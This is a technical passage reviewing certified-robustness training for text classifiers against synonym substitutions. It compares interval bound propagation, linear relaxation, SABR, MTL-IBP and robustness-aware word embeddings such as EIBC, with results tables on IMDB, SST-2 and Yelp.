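Neither paper reports the share of reviews for which its bound proves the answer correct, though both use the term "certified robust accuracy". The 2025 paper uses it for the BiLSTM's 84.3% accuracy on IMDB under PSO. *S-GBT* uses it for the CNN's 90.7% accuracy under PSO on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions sorted by topic, counting only questions the CNN had already classified correctly.

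This matters more than the choice of reviews or synonyms. No future attack within the same synonym sets can reduce IBP's accuracy below its certified 74.2%, but a better search could lower the figures for the newer models, whose published lower bound is zero. The small loss of clean accuracy with growth bound matrices is therefore comparable to that of adversarial training, and it doesn't show that certified training now loses less accuracy.

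IBP proofs take only seconds, so testing how much IBP can prove about a CNN trained this way would be easy. The result might be disappointing, because IBP missed 6 to 33 points of the true robustness of the character-level networks on SST-2, whose training also limited how much each layer could amplify a change.

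## Training with tighter bounds on SST-2

If loose bounds cause the loss of clean accuracy, training with tighter bounds should reduce it. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) tried this on SST-2 in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, which introduced auto_LiRPA, a program that computes bounds for many kinds of network. Clean accuracy was almost the same as with IBP training, and certified accuracy was less than one point higher. The experiment is a weaker test of the explanation than it seems because most of the training still used plain IBP.

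### Linear relaxation

IBP bounds each value in a network with two numbers, a lower and an upper limit. Linear relaxation instead bounds it above and below with linear functions of the input, which preserve the connection between values that depend on the same input. For example, when a network subtracts one copy of x from another, IBP treats the copies as independent, but linear relaxation computes x − x = 0.

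In the toy example, the score of a word with vector (x₁, x₂) is x₁ + x₂, which is already linear and needs no approximation. The allowed inputs are "good" at (1, 0) and "fine" at (0.6, 0.4). Both score 1.0, so the lower bound of 1.0 is exact, and the proof succeeds at the threshold of 0.8, where IBP failed. This minimum is taken over the words themselves. Over the whole box around them, the lowest value of x₁ + x₂ would still be 0.6.

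A ReLU is not linear, so the method encloses it between two lines. If the ReLU's input ranges from −1.5 to 1.5, its output never rises above the line 0.5x + 0.75, which joins the two ends of the curve. The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. CROWN, a widely used form of linear relaxation, uses a slope of 1 if the upper limit of the input is further from zero than the lower limit, and 0 otherwise.

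These lines also introduce errors, but usually smaller ones than IBP's. Xu and colleagues work through a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU layers and one output. The true output range is −33 to 18.9. IBP gives bounds of −56 and 32, while linear relaxation gives −42 and 24.3, removing about 60% of IBP's excess width.

The calculation runs backwards, expressing the output in terms of the last hidden layer, then the layer before, and so on down to the input. To draw the lines around a ReLU, it needs the range of that ReLU's input, and finding all these ranges by linear relaxation would take a separate backward calculation for every hidden unit. For training, Xu and colleagues therefore take these ranges from IBP, which leaves them as loose as before, and run one backward calculation for the output. On CIFAR-10, this took three to four times as long as normal training, compared with about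 twice as long for IBP.

### Enforcing a budget

For a text of n words, the backward calculation ends with a lower bound on the score of the form

b + W₁·e(w₁) + W₂·e(w₂) + … + Wₙ·e(wₙ)

where e(wᵢ) is the vector of the i-th word and Wᵢ holds its coefficients. Replacing a word changes only its own term. To find the worst case within a budget, Xu and colleagues use dynamic programming, which builds up the answer one word at a time. Let g(i, j) be the lowest possible total for the first i words when exactly j of them have changed. The i-th word either stays or changes, so

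g(i, j) = min( g(i−1, j) + Wᵢ·e(wᵢ), g(i−1, j−1) + lowest Wᵢ·e(w′) )

where w′ ranges over the substitutes for the i-th word. The lower limit on the score is the smallest of g(n, 0), g(n, 1) and so on up to the budget. With 32 words and a budget of six, the table has only about 200 entries, however many variants the sentence has.

This handles the budget better than the convex hull of Huang and colleagues. In the earlier example with 20 replaceable words, a budget of three and one especially harmful synonym, the hull doubled the true worst case, but dynamic programming gives it exactly. (Since the terms are independent, adding up the three largest drops would give the same answer.)

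The hull also works only if the first layer is linear, so it can't be used with the LSTM. In a Transformer, the attention-based architecture behind BERT, the first layer can process each word separately. The hull then overstates how much each word can change without limiting how many words change, so its bounds are looser than with no budget at all. Xu and colleagues therefore ran IBP as if every word could change at once, and its certified accuracy is the same at a budget of one as at six. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, found the constant figures odd and hoped they did not indicate a bug.

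### Networks and training schedule

Both networks are very small, with one layer and a hidden size of 64. The LSTM reads the sentence in both directions, and the Transformer has four attention heads. The Transformer's layer normalization rescales the values at each position, and Xu and colleagues removed its variance terms to make the network easier to verify. They cut every input to 32 tokens. The substitution sets follow the recipe of Jia and colleagues, including the language-model filter, but with a budget of up to six words.

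Training takes 25 passes through the data. Over the first ten, the substitutes' vectors move from the original word's vector to their true positions, while the weight of the linear bounds falls from 1 to 0 and IBP takes over. The last 15 passes use IBP alone, so the "tighter" method is IBP training with a better start. Xu and colleagues also tried keeping the linear bounds throughout, but only with a training budget of one word.

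### Results at a budget of six

These are the results in percent. For the certified models they are means and standard deviations over five random seeds.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Normal | 84.9 | 0.6 |
| LSTM | IBP | 79.8 ± 1.09 | 76.2 ± 1.67 |
| LSTM | Tighter | 79.4 ± 1.47 | 76.6 ± 1.42 |
| Transformer | Normal | 82.0 | 38.7 |
| Transformer | IBP | 78.4 ± 0.34 | 76.6 ± 0.30 |
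| Transformer | Tighter | 78.5 ± 0.08 | 77.4 ± 0.19 |

With the tighter method, the loss in clean accuracy rises from 5.1 to 5.5 points for the LSTM and falls from 3.6 to 3.5 points for the Transformer. Both changes are too small to be meaningful given the spread between seeds.

The LSTM's gain of 0.4 points in certified accuracy is also noise, since the difference between the two means has a standard error of about 1 point. IBP ignores the budget, so a single IBP run with a training budget of one accidentally repeated the experiment with a budget of six. That run reached 81.3% clean and 78.2% certified accuracy, 1.5 and 2.0 points above the five-seed means, which confirms that the LSTM's results are noisy.

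The Transformer's gain of 0.8 points is about five standard errors, so it is probably real, but it is only about 15 of the 1,821 test sentences. Some of the gain may come from the testing rather than the training. Xu and colleagues apparently tested each model with the bounds listed in its row of the table, IBP for one and linear bounds for the other, and tighter bounds can certify more sentences on the same network.

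However, testing with tighter bounds could have gained little. The IBP-trained Transformer's certified accuracy is only 1.8 points below its clean accuracy, and that gap includes both accuracy lost to substitutions and slack in the bounds. IBP training lowers clean accuracy by twice as much.

### Keeping the tighter bounds throughout

The runs with a training budget of one are a better test of whether loose bounds cause the clean cost. These are single runs, in percent:

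| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified, one word | Certified, six words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | IBP | 81.3 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| LSTM | Tighter at the start | 81.3 | 79.0 | 78.6 |
| LSTM | Tighter throughout | 81.7 | 77.3 | 72.0 |
| Transformer | IBP | 78.7 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| Transformer | Tighter at the start | 78.5 | 77.3 | 77.1 |
| Transformer | Tighter throughout | 79.2 | 77.0 | 73.9 |

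Keeping the linear bounds throughout training raises clean accuracy by 0.4 to 0.5 points over IBP, a small part of the more than 3 points lost to certified training. The LSTM's gain is well within the noise. Models trained with linear bounds throughout also have an easier task, because these bounds respect the budget and the network has to withstand only one replacement. For the same reason, they certify fewer sentences at a budget of six. Models that finish with IBP have effectively trained against unlimited replacements, so a larger budget barely affects them.

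A drop of about 3 points in clean accuracy is surprisingly large for a single replaced word. In the enumeration experiments on SST, adversarial training against three replacements did not lower clean accuracy. Those experiments used different synonym lists, but the substitutions themselves seem unlikely to explain the whole drop here. Poor optimization could contribute, and so could loose inner ranges, which even these runs still take from IBP.

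The same mixed schedule helped more on images. Xu and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10 with shifts of 8/255 and found that it raised clean accuracy by 1.2 to 4.2 points and certified accuracy by 2.0 to 2.9 points over IBP. Those networks have many layers, and IBP's errors grow with each layer, which leaves more for tighter bounds to correct. Another reviewer noted that both text networks have only one layer and asked whether the method would still work with more. Deeper text networks would also better test how much clean accuracy certified training loses.

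### Proofs for the normally trained Transformer

Tighter bounds certify far more sentences on a network that has had no certified training. For the normally trained Transformer, linear relaxation certifies 65.0% of the test sentences at a budget of one, 44.5% at three and 38.7% at six, while IBP certifies 0.6% at every budget. For these proofs, Xu and colleagues also used linear relaxation for the inner ranges, which is usually too slow for training.

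After certified training, the two kinds of bound differ by less than a point, so IBP's looseness no longer shows up as slack.

Linear relaxation certified none of the sentences for the normally trained LSTM, while IBP certified 0.6%. Linear relaxation usually gives tighter bounds than IBP, but not always, because a line that fits a ReLU well on average can fit badly at the point that determines the bound.

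### Why tighter bounds can be harder to train with

Jovanović and Balunović prove that if one certification method is always tighter than another, the best network for the tighter method has at least as high a certified accuracy, because the tighter method certifies everything the looser one does. If training with tighter bounds gives worse results, the training procedure must have failed to find that network.

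Training with tighter bounds often fails to improve certified accuracy. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, a convolutional network reached 86.8% certified accuracy with IBP training and 70.2% with CROWN. Xu and colleagues' combination of IBP inside the network and linear bounds at the output reached 75.4% when used throughout training. The clearest case is hBox, which computes a ReLU exactly if the sign of its input is certain and uses intervals otherwise. Its bounds are always at least as tight as IBP's, but it reached only 83.7%.

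Jovanović and Balunović give two reasons. One is that the bounds can jump when a weight changes slightly. In one of their examples, the input x lies between −1 and 1, two hidden units each compute ReLU(x + w), and the network subtracts one from the other, so its output is always 0. While the weight w is between −1 and 1, the sign of x + w is uncertain, and both IBP and hBox give a lower bound of −(1 + w). When w reaches 1, x + w can no longer be negative, so hBox treats the units exactly and its lower bound jumps from −2 to 0, while IBP's stays at −2.

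Training changes weights by following the slope of the loss, which doesn't show whether there is a jump further along. Below w = 1, the lower limit −(1 + w) rises as w falls, so training lowers w, away from the point where the bound becomes exact. CROWN's bounds jump similarly when the slope of its lower line switches between 0 and 1.

The other reason is sensitivity, Jovanović and Balunović's term for how complicated the bounds are as a function of the weights. IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in the weights of the first layer. CROWN's upper line around a ReLU has the slope u/(u − l), where u and l are the bounds on the ReLU's input and also depend on the weights. The output bounds therefore become ratios of polynomials, and each further layer raises their degree. By their formulas, the degree for a network with three linear layers of 100 units can reach 60,000 with CROWN and 20,100 when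 IBP bounds the inner layers, compared with 1 for IBP alone. Such functions have many local optima where training can get stuck.

Looser bounds still lower certified accuracy when other things are equal. In another experiment on MNIST, Jovanović and Balunović widened every IBP interval by a fixed amount on each side before each ReLU, which loosens the bounds without introducing jumps. Certified accuracy fell from 85.4% with a widening of 0.01 to 80.0% with 1 and 73.4% with 2. They also modified the tighter methods to remove jumps or reduce sensitivity, but fixing one problem often made another worse, and none of the modified methods beat IBP. Starting with tight bounds and then switching to IBP often beats using IBP throughout, which is why the main schedule of Xu and colleagues ends with IBP.

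This may have affected the text networks less because they have only one layer. With linear bounds throughout, certified accuracy at a budget of one was 0.9 points below IBP's for the LSTM and 0.1 points above it for the Transformer, compared with an 11-point drop on MNIST.

### What IBP does to the weights

IBP training tightens its bounds by changing the network's weights. Mao and colleagues calculate that in a two-layer linear network with 500 hidden units and random weights, the tightness is about 0.056, so IBP's intervals are about 18 times as wide as the true range. Shrinking all the weights doesn't improve the tightness, because the true range shrinks in the same proportion as the intervals. The weights have to move towards the restrictive sign pattern under which IBP is exact.

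IBP training restricts the network even when robustness does not require it. Mao and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with shifts of different sizes. At the largest size, IBP training raised tightness to 0.98, almost the maximum. For shifts up to about 1.3/255, the restriction lowered both clean and certified accuracy compared with methods that restrict the network less. The extra tightness raised certified accuracy only for shifts above about 2.6/255, where it made enough additional proofs possible.

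COLT, a certified training method that uses no IBP bounds, can produce a robust network with very little tightness. At shifts of 2/255, the COLT-trained network had a tightness of 0.009, compared with 0.803 for an IBP-trained network of the same architecture. Its clean accuracy was 78.4% and its certified accuracy was 60.7%, 15.4 and 9.4 percentage points higher than IBP's. At 8/255, COLT's clean accuracy was still 9.5 points higher, but its certified accuracy was 4.3 points lower.

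Loose bounds can reduce clean accuracy in two ways, and the SST-2 experiment mainly tests one of them. It uses a tighter output bound for part of training, but the network remains under pressure from IBP for the last 15 passes. The image results suggest that easing this pressure is more effective than tightening the bound.

### Bounding only part of the region

SABR constrains the model less by applying IBP to a smaller box. It searches the allowed region for a harmful input, as adversarial training does. Then it draws a small box around that input, inside the region, and minimises the IBP loss for this box only. A full-size box gives ordinary IBP training, and a box of size zero gives adversarial training.

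The loss is no longer a proved upper limit, because a worse input may lie outside the small box. The certificates are still valid because the proof after training covers the whole region. But the network's IBP bounds are looser than after full IBP training, so the proof needs a more precise and much slower verifier.

Mao and colleagues compared SABR with IBP and with IBP-R, which trains on harmful inputs and uses the IBP bounds only as a mild penalty. On CIFAR-10, with the same architecture for all three methods, they found these accuracies in percent:

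| Shift | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.93 | 55.85 |
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.43 | 60.87 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.24 | 62.84 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 47.35 | 34.17 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 50.78 | 34.12 |

SABR gains 11 points of clean accuracy and 7 points of certified accuracy at the smaller shift, but 3.4 points of clean accuracy and no certified accuracy at the larger one. *Certified Training* (2022), which introduced SABR, reports similar figures of 79.52% clean and 62.57% certified accuracy in one setting, and 52.00% and 35.25% in the other. Accuracy under attack was 65.76% and 35.70%, so the slack was at most 3.2 and 0.5 points. A method that restricts the network less can certify more images even if it leaves more slack.

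Network size matters much less than the restriction. When Mao and colleagues doubled the width of the IBP-trained network at 2/255, its clean accuracy rose by only 0.13 points. Shrinking SABR's box raised both clean and certified accuracy until the box's radius was about 40% of the full radius.

MTL-IBP, another method of this kind, minimises a weighted average of the IBP loss for the whole region and the loss on a harmful input. Jia and colleagues used almost the same formula on IMDB, but with the loss on the unaltered input instead of the harmful one.

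SABR and MTL-IBP were still the strongest methods at small shifts in 2026. Kaulen and colleagues looked for the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy, those where one can't rise without the other falling. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and at 1/255 on the harder Tiny ImageNet, all of these combinations came from SABR or MTL-IBP. SABR generally had higher clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP had slightly higher certified accuracy. At 8/255, the four methods differed little, and some of the best combinations came from IBP and CROWN-IBP, which had the highest certified accuracy among networks with high clean accuracy.

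Most published image results are probably somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate validation images, the results were always worse. The slow verifier took 1,585 hours to check the selected SABR networks at 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 227 hours and left the best combinations unchanged.

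*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) also applied the idea beyond classifiers, using boxes of one tenth the full radius to train variational autoencoders, networks that compress images and reconstruct them. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the error on unaltered images fell from 0.0062 to 0.0054, while the certified worst-case error barely changed, from 0.0153 to 0.0151.

None of the synonym experiments described so far uses SABR or MTL-IBP. The most similar method for text is that of Zhang and colleagues, which searches for some edits and bounds the others. In their experiment with typos and swapped letters, it gained about as much clean accuracy over pure interval training as SABR does on CIFAR-10 at the smaller shift, although swaps are much harder to bound with intervals than synonyms are.

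Adapting SABR to synonyms looks straightforward. Jia and colleagues already shrink each word's box towards the original word at the start of training. SABR would instead shrink the box towards a harmful substitute and keep it small until training ends. Searches such as ASCC are fast enough to find such a substitute at every step. Certifying the trained network would be harder, because plain IBP would probably prove less about it. Testing every variant could often replace a precise verifier on SST-2, but not on IMDB.

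## Frozen, adapted and retrained word embeddings

SABR uses small boxes only during training, so the final proof must still cover the whole allowed region. For images, the allowed pixel shifts fix the size of that region. A text classifier's word vectors are part of the model, so training can move synonyms closer together and shrink the region. EIBC, a 2023 method, does this and certifies 84.78% of the IMDB test reviews, more than the 81% that the 2019 certified CNN classifies correctly without any attack.

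### How word vectors determine the box

In each coordinate, the first box runs from the lowest value in the substitution set to the highest. A linear layer turns half-widths r into |W|r, so halving the box's widths halves the widths of the layer's output intervals. A ReLU never widens an interval. A box contained in a larger one therefore gives bounds at least as tight in every later layer.

The boxes need to be small only relative to the distances between words that the classifier has to tell apart. Halving all the word vectors and doubling the next layer's weights would halve the boxes but leave the scores and their limits unchanged.

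The direction in which synonyms differ matters too. In the toy example, "good" is at (1, 0), "fine" is at (0.6, 0.4), and the box around them allows scores from 0.6 to 1.4. If each word is instead described by the sum and the difference of its coordinates, "good" becomes (1, 1) and "fine" becomes (1, 0.2). The new box has no width in the first coordinate, which is the score, so the score is exactly 1.0 and the proof succeeds at the threshold of 0.8. The words now differ only in a coordinate that the classifier does not use, although they are no closer together.

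This works only if the change of coordinates comes before the box is built. A box built in the old coordinates runs from 0.6 to 1 in one coordinate and from 0 to 0.4 in the other, and adding these intervals gives 0.6 to 1.4 again.

A badly oriented box can be very loose when embeddings have 300 coordinates. Suppose a word and its only synonym differ by 0.1 in every coordinate, and the score adds up the coordinates with random weights of +1 and −1. Most of the differences cancel, so the two scores typically differ by about 0.1 × √300, or 1.7. Across the box, however, the score can vary by 0.1 × 300, or 30, which is about 17 times as much.

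### A trained layer over fixed vectors

Jia and colleagues keep the GloVe vectors fixed but pass each one through a trained linear layer and a ReLU before drawing the box. The linear layer can rotate the vectors as in the toy example. The ReLU also helps, because a coordinate that is negative for a word and all its synonyms becomes zero for all of them and adds no width to the box.

Without this layer, or with the box drawn before it, certified accuracy on IMDB development reviews never exceeded 52.2%, compared with 72.5% in the main setting. The network with the box drawn first has the same layers as the main one and can compute the same functions, so its loss of at least 20 points comes from the bounds and not from a lack of capacity. Jia and colleagues don't report clean accuracies for these networks.

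For each word with neighbours, they also measured the box's size by dividing its width in each coordinate by the standard deviation of that coordinate over the whole vocabulary, then averaging the results. This removes the effect of shrinking all the vectors. After certified training of the CNN, the box was smaller than the original GloVe box for 78.2% of the words, compared with 54.5% after normal training. The second figure is not much more than half, so normal training has little tendency to shrink the boxes. These percentages don't show how much smaller the boxes became.

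In principle, the box could come even later, after any amount of processing of single words, as long as it comes before the network combines information from different words. Jia and colleagues used one layer of such processing.

### Counter-fitted vectors on SST

Huang and colleagues repeated their word-level experiments on SST with counter-fitted vectors in place of the original ones, again keeping them fixed during training. With a budget of one word, the number of examples that IBP could prove robust for the normally trained network rose by "up to 33.2%".

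They don't say whether this means percentage points. It probably does, because they write that IBP failed on most examples with GloVe and that the new figures are "substantially higher". A relative increase of a third would add few sentences to the small number on which IBP succeeded with GloVe. An increase in percentage points would add about 600 of the 1,821 test sentences.

Accuracy under attack and exact robust accuracy rose too, so the new vectors made the networks more robust as well as easier to certify. The network that had certified training also improved in exact and certified accuracy. Clean accuracy fell slightly.

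This test somewhat favours counter-fitting because the substitution sets come from the same paraphrase database as the synonym pairs that counter-fitting pulls together. An attacker with a different synonym list would probably find synonyms whose embeddings are further apart.

### The EIBC loss

Counter-fitting aims to bring synonyms together in general, without regard to boxes. EIBC, short for Embedding Interval Bound Constraint, trains the vectors specifically for small boxes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, start from GloVe and minimise this loss for each word w in a text:

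D(w) − average of min(d(w, v), α) + α

D(w) measures the size of the box as the sum, over all coordinates, of the distance from w to the furthest synonym in that coordinate. The average is over randomly chosen words v, as many as there are synonyms in the largest substitution set. The distance d(w, v) is the sum of the coordinate differences between w and v. Moving v away from w lowers the loss until they are α apart, where α is 10 in the main experiments.

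In the toy example, "good" and "fine" differ by 0.4 in each coordinate, so D is 0.8. If the random word is "awful" at (−1, 0), its distance from "good" is 2. With α = 3, the loss is 0.8 − 2 + 3 = 1.8. Moving "fine" onto "good" would lower the loss by 0.8, and moving "awful" one unit further from "good" would lower it by 1.

EIBC developed from Fast Triplet Metric Learning (FTML), Yang and colleagues' method for training word vectors so that synonyms lie close together. FTML minimises the average distance from a word to its synonyms, whereas EIBC minimises the largest distance in each coordinate. If seven of a word's eight synonyms have the same vector as the word and the eighth is far away, the average distance is small, but the box that a robustness proof must cover is large.

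Wang and colleagues prove that, if the rest of the network is fixed, moving synonyms closer together lowers an upper bound on how much substituting them can change a text's class scores. Without the random words in the loss, training could reduce it by shrinking all the vectors towards a single point, and later layers would have to magnify the remaining differences.

EIBC is combined with two kinds of training. In the first, the word vectors are trained with EIBC for 20 passes through the data and then frozen, and the network is trained normally for one pass. In the second, the vectors are trained with EIBC and the network with IBP at the same time, for half as many passes as when IBP is used alone.

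### Certified accuracy with EIBC

These are the certified accuracies in percent. The first row is the CNN of Jia and colleagues, and the others are a slightly larger CNN with filters spanning two, three and four words:

| Training | IMDB | Yelp | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2019 network | 67.83 | 85.94 | 66.17 |
| IBP, new implementation | 76.73 | 88.72 | 69.15 |
| EIBC, then normal training | 72.37 | 89.51 | 66.86 |
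| EIBC with IBP | 84.78 | 93.66 | 76.95 |

Adding EIBC to IBP raises certified accuracy by 8.1 points on IMDB, 4.9 on Yelp (reviews of businesses) and 7.8 on SST-2. The SST-2 figures come from the development set of about 870 sentences, so each has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

The third row is the clearest evidence that the first box matters. This training computes no bounds for the network, yet IBP certifies 72.37% of the IMDB reviews, compared with 0.1% for the normally trained CNN of 2019. Certified accuracy falls if normal training continues, so Wang and colleagues stop after one pass.

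#### Do the substitution sets match?

Wang and colleagues state that they use the substitutions of Jia and colleagues, but they describe a different similarity limit. They accept up to eight neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, while Yang and colleagues give Jia and colleagues' 2019 limit as a Euclidean distance of 0.5. For vectors of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to a distance of 0.63, so the sets Wang and colleagues use may contain more words.

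They also don't mention the language-model filter. The 67.83% in the first row of the table suggests that they left it out, because it is much closer to the 2019 CNN's result without the filter (about 66% of the development reviews certified) than to its result with the filter (74.2% of the test sample). If so, the new certificates cover more variants than the original ones, and comparing 84.78% with 74.2% understates the progress.

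Omitting the filter would also explain the low IBP result on SST-2. Plain IBP reached 76.2% to 76.6% on the test set in the experiments with tighter bounds, which kept the filter.

Another change makes the task easier. Jia and colleagues deleted the words outside the counter-fitted vocabulary, which an attacker can't replace. Wang and colleagues keep all words that have a GloVe vector, since some short Yelp reviews would otherwise be empty. They measured the effect on IMDB, with these certified accuracies in percent:

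| Training | Extra words deleted | Extra words kept |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 76.16 | 76.73 |
| EIBC, then normal training | 69.54 | 72.37 |
| EIBC with IBP | 82.40 | 84.78 |

Keeping the extra words helps EIBC more than it helps plain IBP. EIBC's gain is 8.1 points when the words are kept and 6.2 points when they are deleted, as in 2019.

Even that is less than the gain from better IBP training. With the same vocabulary, certified accuracy rose by 8.3 points, from 67.83% for the 2019 network to 76.16% for the new implementation. The larger network explains little of this, because with the extra words kept, the original architecture scored 76.00% and the larger one 76.73%. Most of the gain probably comes from the training settings. Wang and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually instead of stopping early, and raised the final weight of the upper limit from 0.8 to 1. This supports the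 suspicion that imperfect training held back the 2019 networks, independently of how loose their bounds were.

### How much clean cost remains

Wang and colleagues do not report a table of clean accuracies, but their other results put an upper limit on the loss of clean accuracy. EIBC with IBP kept 86.1% accuracy under the genetic attack on 1,000 IMDB reviews. A review counts towards that figure only if the model also classifies the original text correctly, so clean accuracy on that sample was at least 86.1%. Yang and colleagues, who use similar networks and also keep the extra words, report 89.7% for a normally trained CNN. On these figures, clean accuracy fell by at most about 3.6 points, less than half of the 8.0 points that IBP lost in the same 2022 study.

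The estimate is uncertain by a point or more because the accuracies were measured on different samples. For plain IBP, accuracy under the genetic attack was 74.9%, below the certified accuracy of 76.73%, which would be impossible on the same sample. With the extra words deleted, the certified accuracy gives a safer but weaker limit. Normal training reached 89% in 2019 and EIBC with IBP certifies 82.4%, so clean cost, substitution loss and slack total about 6.6 points. In 2019 they totaled 15 points, including 8 from the clean cost.

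The vectors may not account for all of the improvement. The better-trained IBP network may also have had higher clean accuracy than the 2019 network, but Wang and colleagues don't report it.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues isolates the vectors. They took vectors that FTML had trained, froze them, and trained new networks on them normally, with no other defence. These are the IMDB accuracies in percent:

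| Network | Frozen vectors | Clean | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | GloVe | 89.3 | 0.9 |
| CNN | FTML, trained with a CNN | 87.3 | 79.9 |
| CNN | FTML, trained with an LSTM | 87.0 | 79.2 |
| LSTM | GloVe | 89.4 | 1.9 |
| LSTM | FTML, trained with a CNN | 87.9 | 80.2 |
| LSTM | FTML, trained with an LSTM | 87.8 | 80.7 |

Almost all of the robustness comes from the vectors, and it transfers between architectures. Clean accuracy falls by only 1.5 to 2.3 points, although the new vectors make many synonyms nearly indistinguishable. Losing the distinction between words such as "worst" and "toughest" therefore explains only a small part of IBP's 8-point clean cost on IMDB. Most of the rest must come from the bounds or the training procedure. (FTML provides no certificates, so a stronger attack might find these networks less robust than they look.)

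Later comparisons mostly do not reflect this progress. *S-GBT* starts from pretrained GloVe vectors and is compared with the older IBP results but not with EIBC. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) still draws its boxes around a word and up to eight counter-fitted neighbours, as in 2019.

### Which parts of EIBC matter

The push away from random words is essential for clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues varied α for EIBC with normal training on IMDB. When α was low, all the words lay close together and the boxes were small, so clean accuracy dropped sharply and certified accuracy was only slightly lower. Raising α improved clean accuracy, but beyond a certain point the boxes grew and certified accuracy fell. In the corresponding experiment with FTML, clean accuracy was lowest when there was no push.

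The distance measure used in the loss also affects how many reviews can be certified. EIBC with IBP certified 84.78% of the IMDB reviews when the loss summed the coordinate differences, 81.47% when it used Euclidean distance, and 60.60% when it counted only the largest coordinate difference, which is 16 points below IBP without EIBC. With that last loss, each training step narrows the box in only one of its 300 coordinates.

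In another test, the networks were trained on only a random share of each word's synonyms and then tested against all of them. The certified accuracy of plain IBP fell quickly as the share shrank, while that of EIBC with normal training was fairly stable, probably because synonym sets overlap. If "fine" is missing from the set of "good" but both are neighbours of "nice", training still pulls their embeddings together.

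### Synonym chains

The same overlap can also pull together words that are not synonyms. A chain of neighbours connects "good" and "bad" in the counter-fitted vectors, although the two are not neighbours themselves, so both ended up in the group of 19,122 words that Jia and colleagues found.

Such chains limit how small the boxes can be. The distance between the two ends of a chain is at most the sum of the distances between neighbours. If ten replacements lead from "good" to "bad" and the classifier needs the two words to be 10 units apart, at least one pair of neighbours must be at least 1 unit apart. Training can change how the distance is divided among the pairs, but the total must still be at least 10 units.

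The Synonym Encoding Method puts it all in a few places. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, replace each word with a code before the network reads it, and go through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the rarest:

1. If a word has no code yet but some of its neighbours do, it takes the code of the nearest one.
2. If none of its neighbours has a code, the word becomes its own code.
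3. Any neighbours still without a code then take the word's code.

Suppose the chain is good – decent – tolerable – poor – bad, and that "good", "bad" and "poor" are the most frequent words, in that order. "Good" becomes a code, which is also assigned to "decent". "Bad" becomes another, which is also assigned to "poor". "Tolerable" has a coded neighbour on each side and takes the code of the nearer one, say "decent". The network then gets the same input for "tolerable" as for "good", and the same input for "poor" as for "bad". Most replacements therefore have no effect, but changing "poor" to "tolerable" has the same effect as changing "bad" to "good".

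FTML can place words at intermediate distances. Yang and colleagues give the example of "substantial", which belongs to two groups of synonyms because it has several meanings. Synonym encoding has to assign it to one group and loses the connection to the other. After FTML training, its average distance was 0.0004 from the words in one group, 3.85 from those in the other and 6.69 from an unrelated group. The compromise is very uneven, because "substantial" has practically merged with the first group and is still more than half as far from the second as from the unrelated words. But FTML is much more robust on IMDB, where the CNN reaches 81.1% accuracy under the PWWS attack, against 62.2% with synonym encoding.

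Yang and colleagues also tested both methods on tasks with more classes. From their results for the CNN, the clean cost in percentage points is:

| Task | IBP | Synonym encoding | FTML |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, two classes | 8.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Yelp, five classes | 10.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Yahoo! Answers, ten topics | 9.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

Merging synonyms reduces accuracy somewhat more when the classifier has to make finer distinctions, but still much less than IBP with GloVe vectors does on any of the three tasks.

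Wang and colleagues tested EIBC only on sentiment, where few synonym replacements change the correct label. Its loss doesn't depend on the labels, so it brings the embeddings of "kid" and "girl" together even for a task where the difference matters. On SNLI, where one such replacement can turn entailment into neutral, clean accuracy could fall considerably more. There appear to be no published results for EIBC on sentence pairs.

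## Recurrent and state-space models

EIBC's results come from a CNN, in which every word passes through the same few layers. A recurrent network updates a stored state after each word. The first word of a 200-word review affects the final state only through 200 updates, and interval bounds can loosen at each one. Newer recurrent networks such as Mamba have a simpler update that avoids this problem, but so far they have not clearly lost less clean accuracy than a CNN. The training schedule has affected that loss far more than the type of network has.

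### How boxes grow from word to word

Suppose the state consists of two numbers, p and q, and each word updates them as follows:

new p = 0.6p + 0.6q

new q = 0.6q − 0.6p

Over two updates some terms cancel, so p becomes 0.72q and q becomes −0.72p. The state therefore shrinks. If p and q start between −1 and 1, they lie within ±0.72 after two words and ±0.19 after ten.

IBP handles one update at a time. After the first word, p and q can each be anywhere from −1.2 to 1.2, but they can't both be 1.2, because p reaches 1.2 only when the new q is 0. IBP's box includes that impossible combination anyway, so at the next word IBP computes a bound of 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.44 instead of 0.72. The box grows by 20% per word and reaches ±6.2 after ten words, 32 times the true range.

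Xie and Alanwar use this recurrence with some new uncertainty at each step. If every word also shifts both numbers by the same amount, at most ε/2 in either direction, the true state stays within 4.7ε of zero, but the box reaches about ±23,000ε after 50 words.

An LSTM uses the new word and its own previous output to compute gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the stored state to keep, how much to add and how much to output. These calculations mix the previous outputs with positive and negative weights, so the box again has corners that no input can produce. An LSTM's outputs always lie between −1 and 1, so the box can't grow beyond that range, but once it covers most of the range it is useless for a proof.

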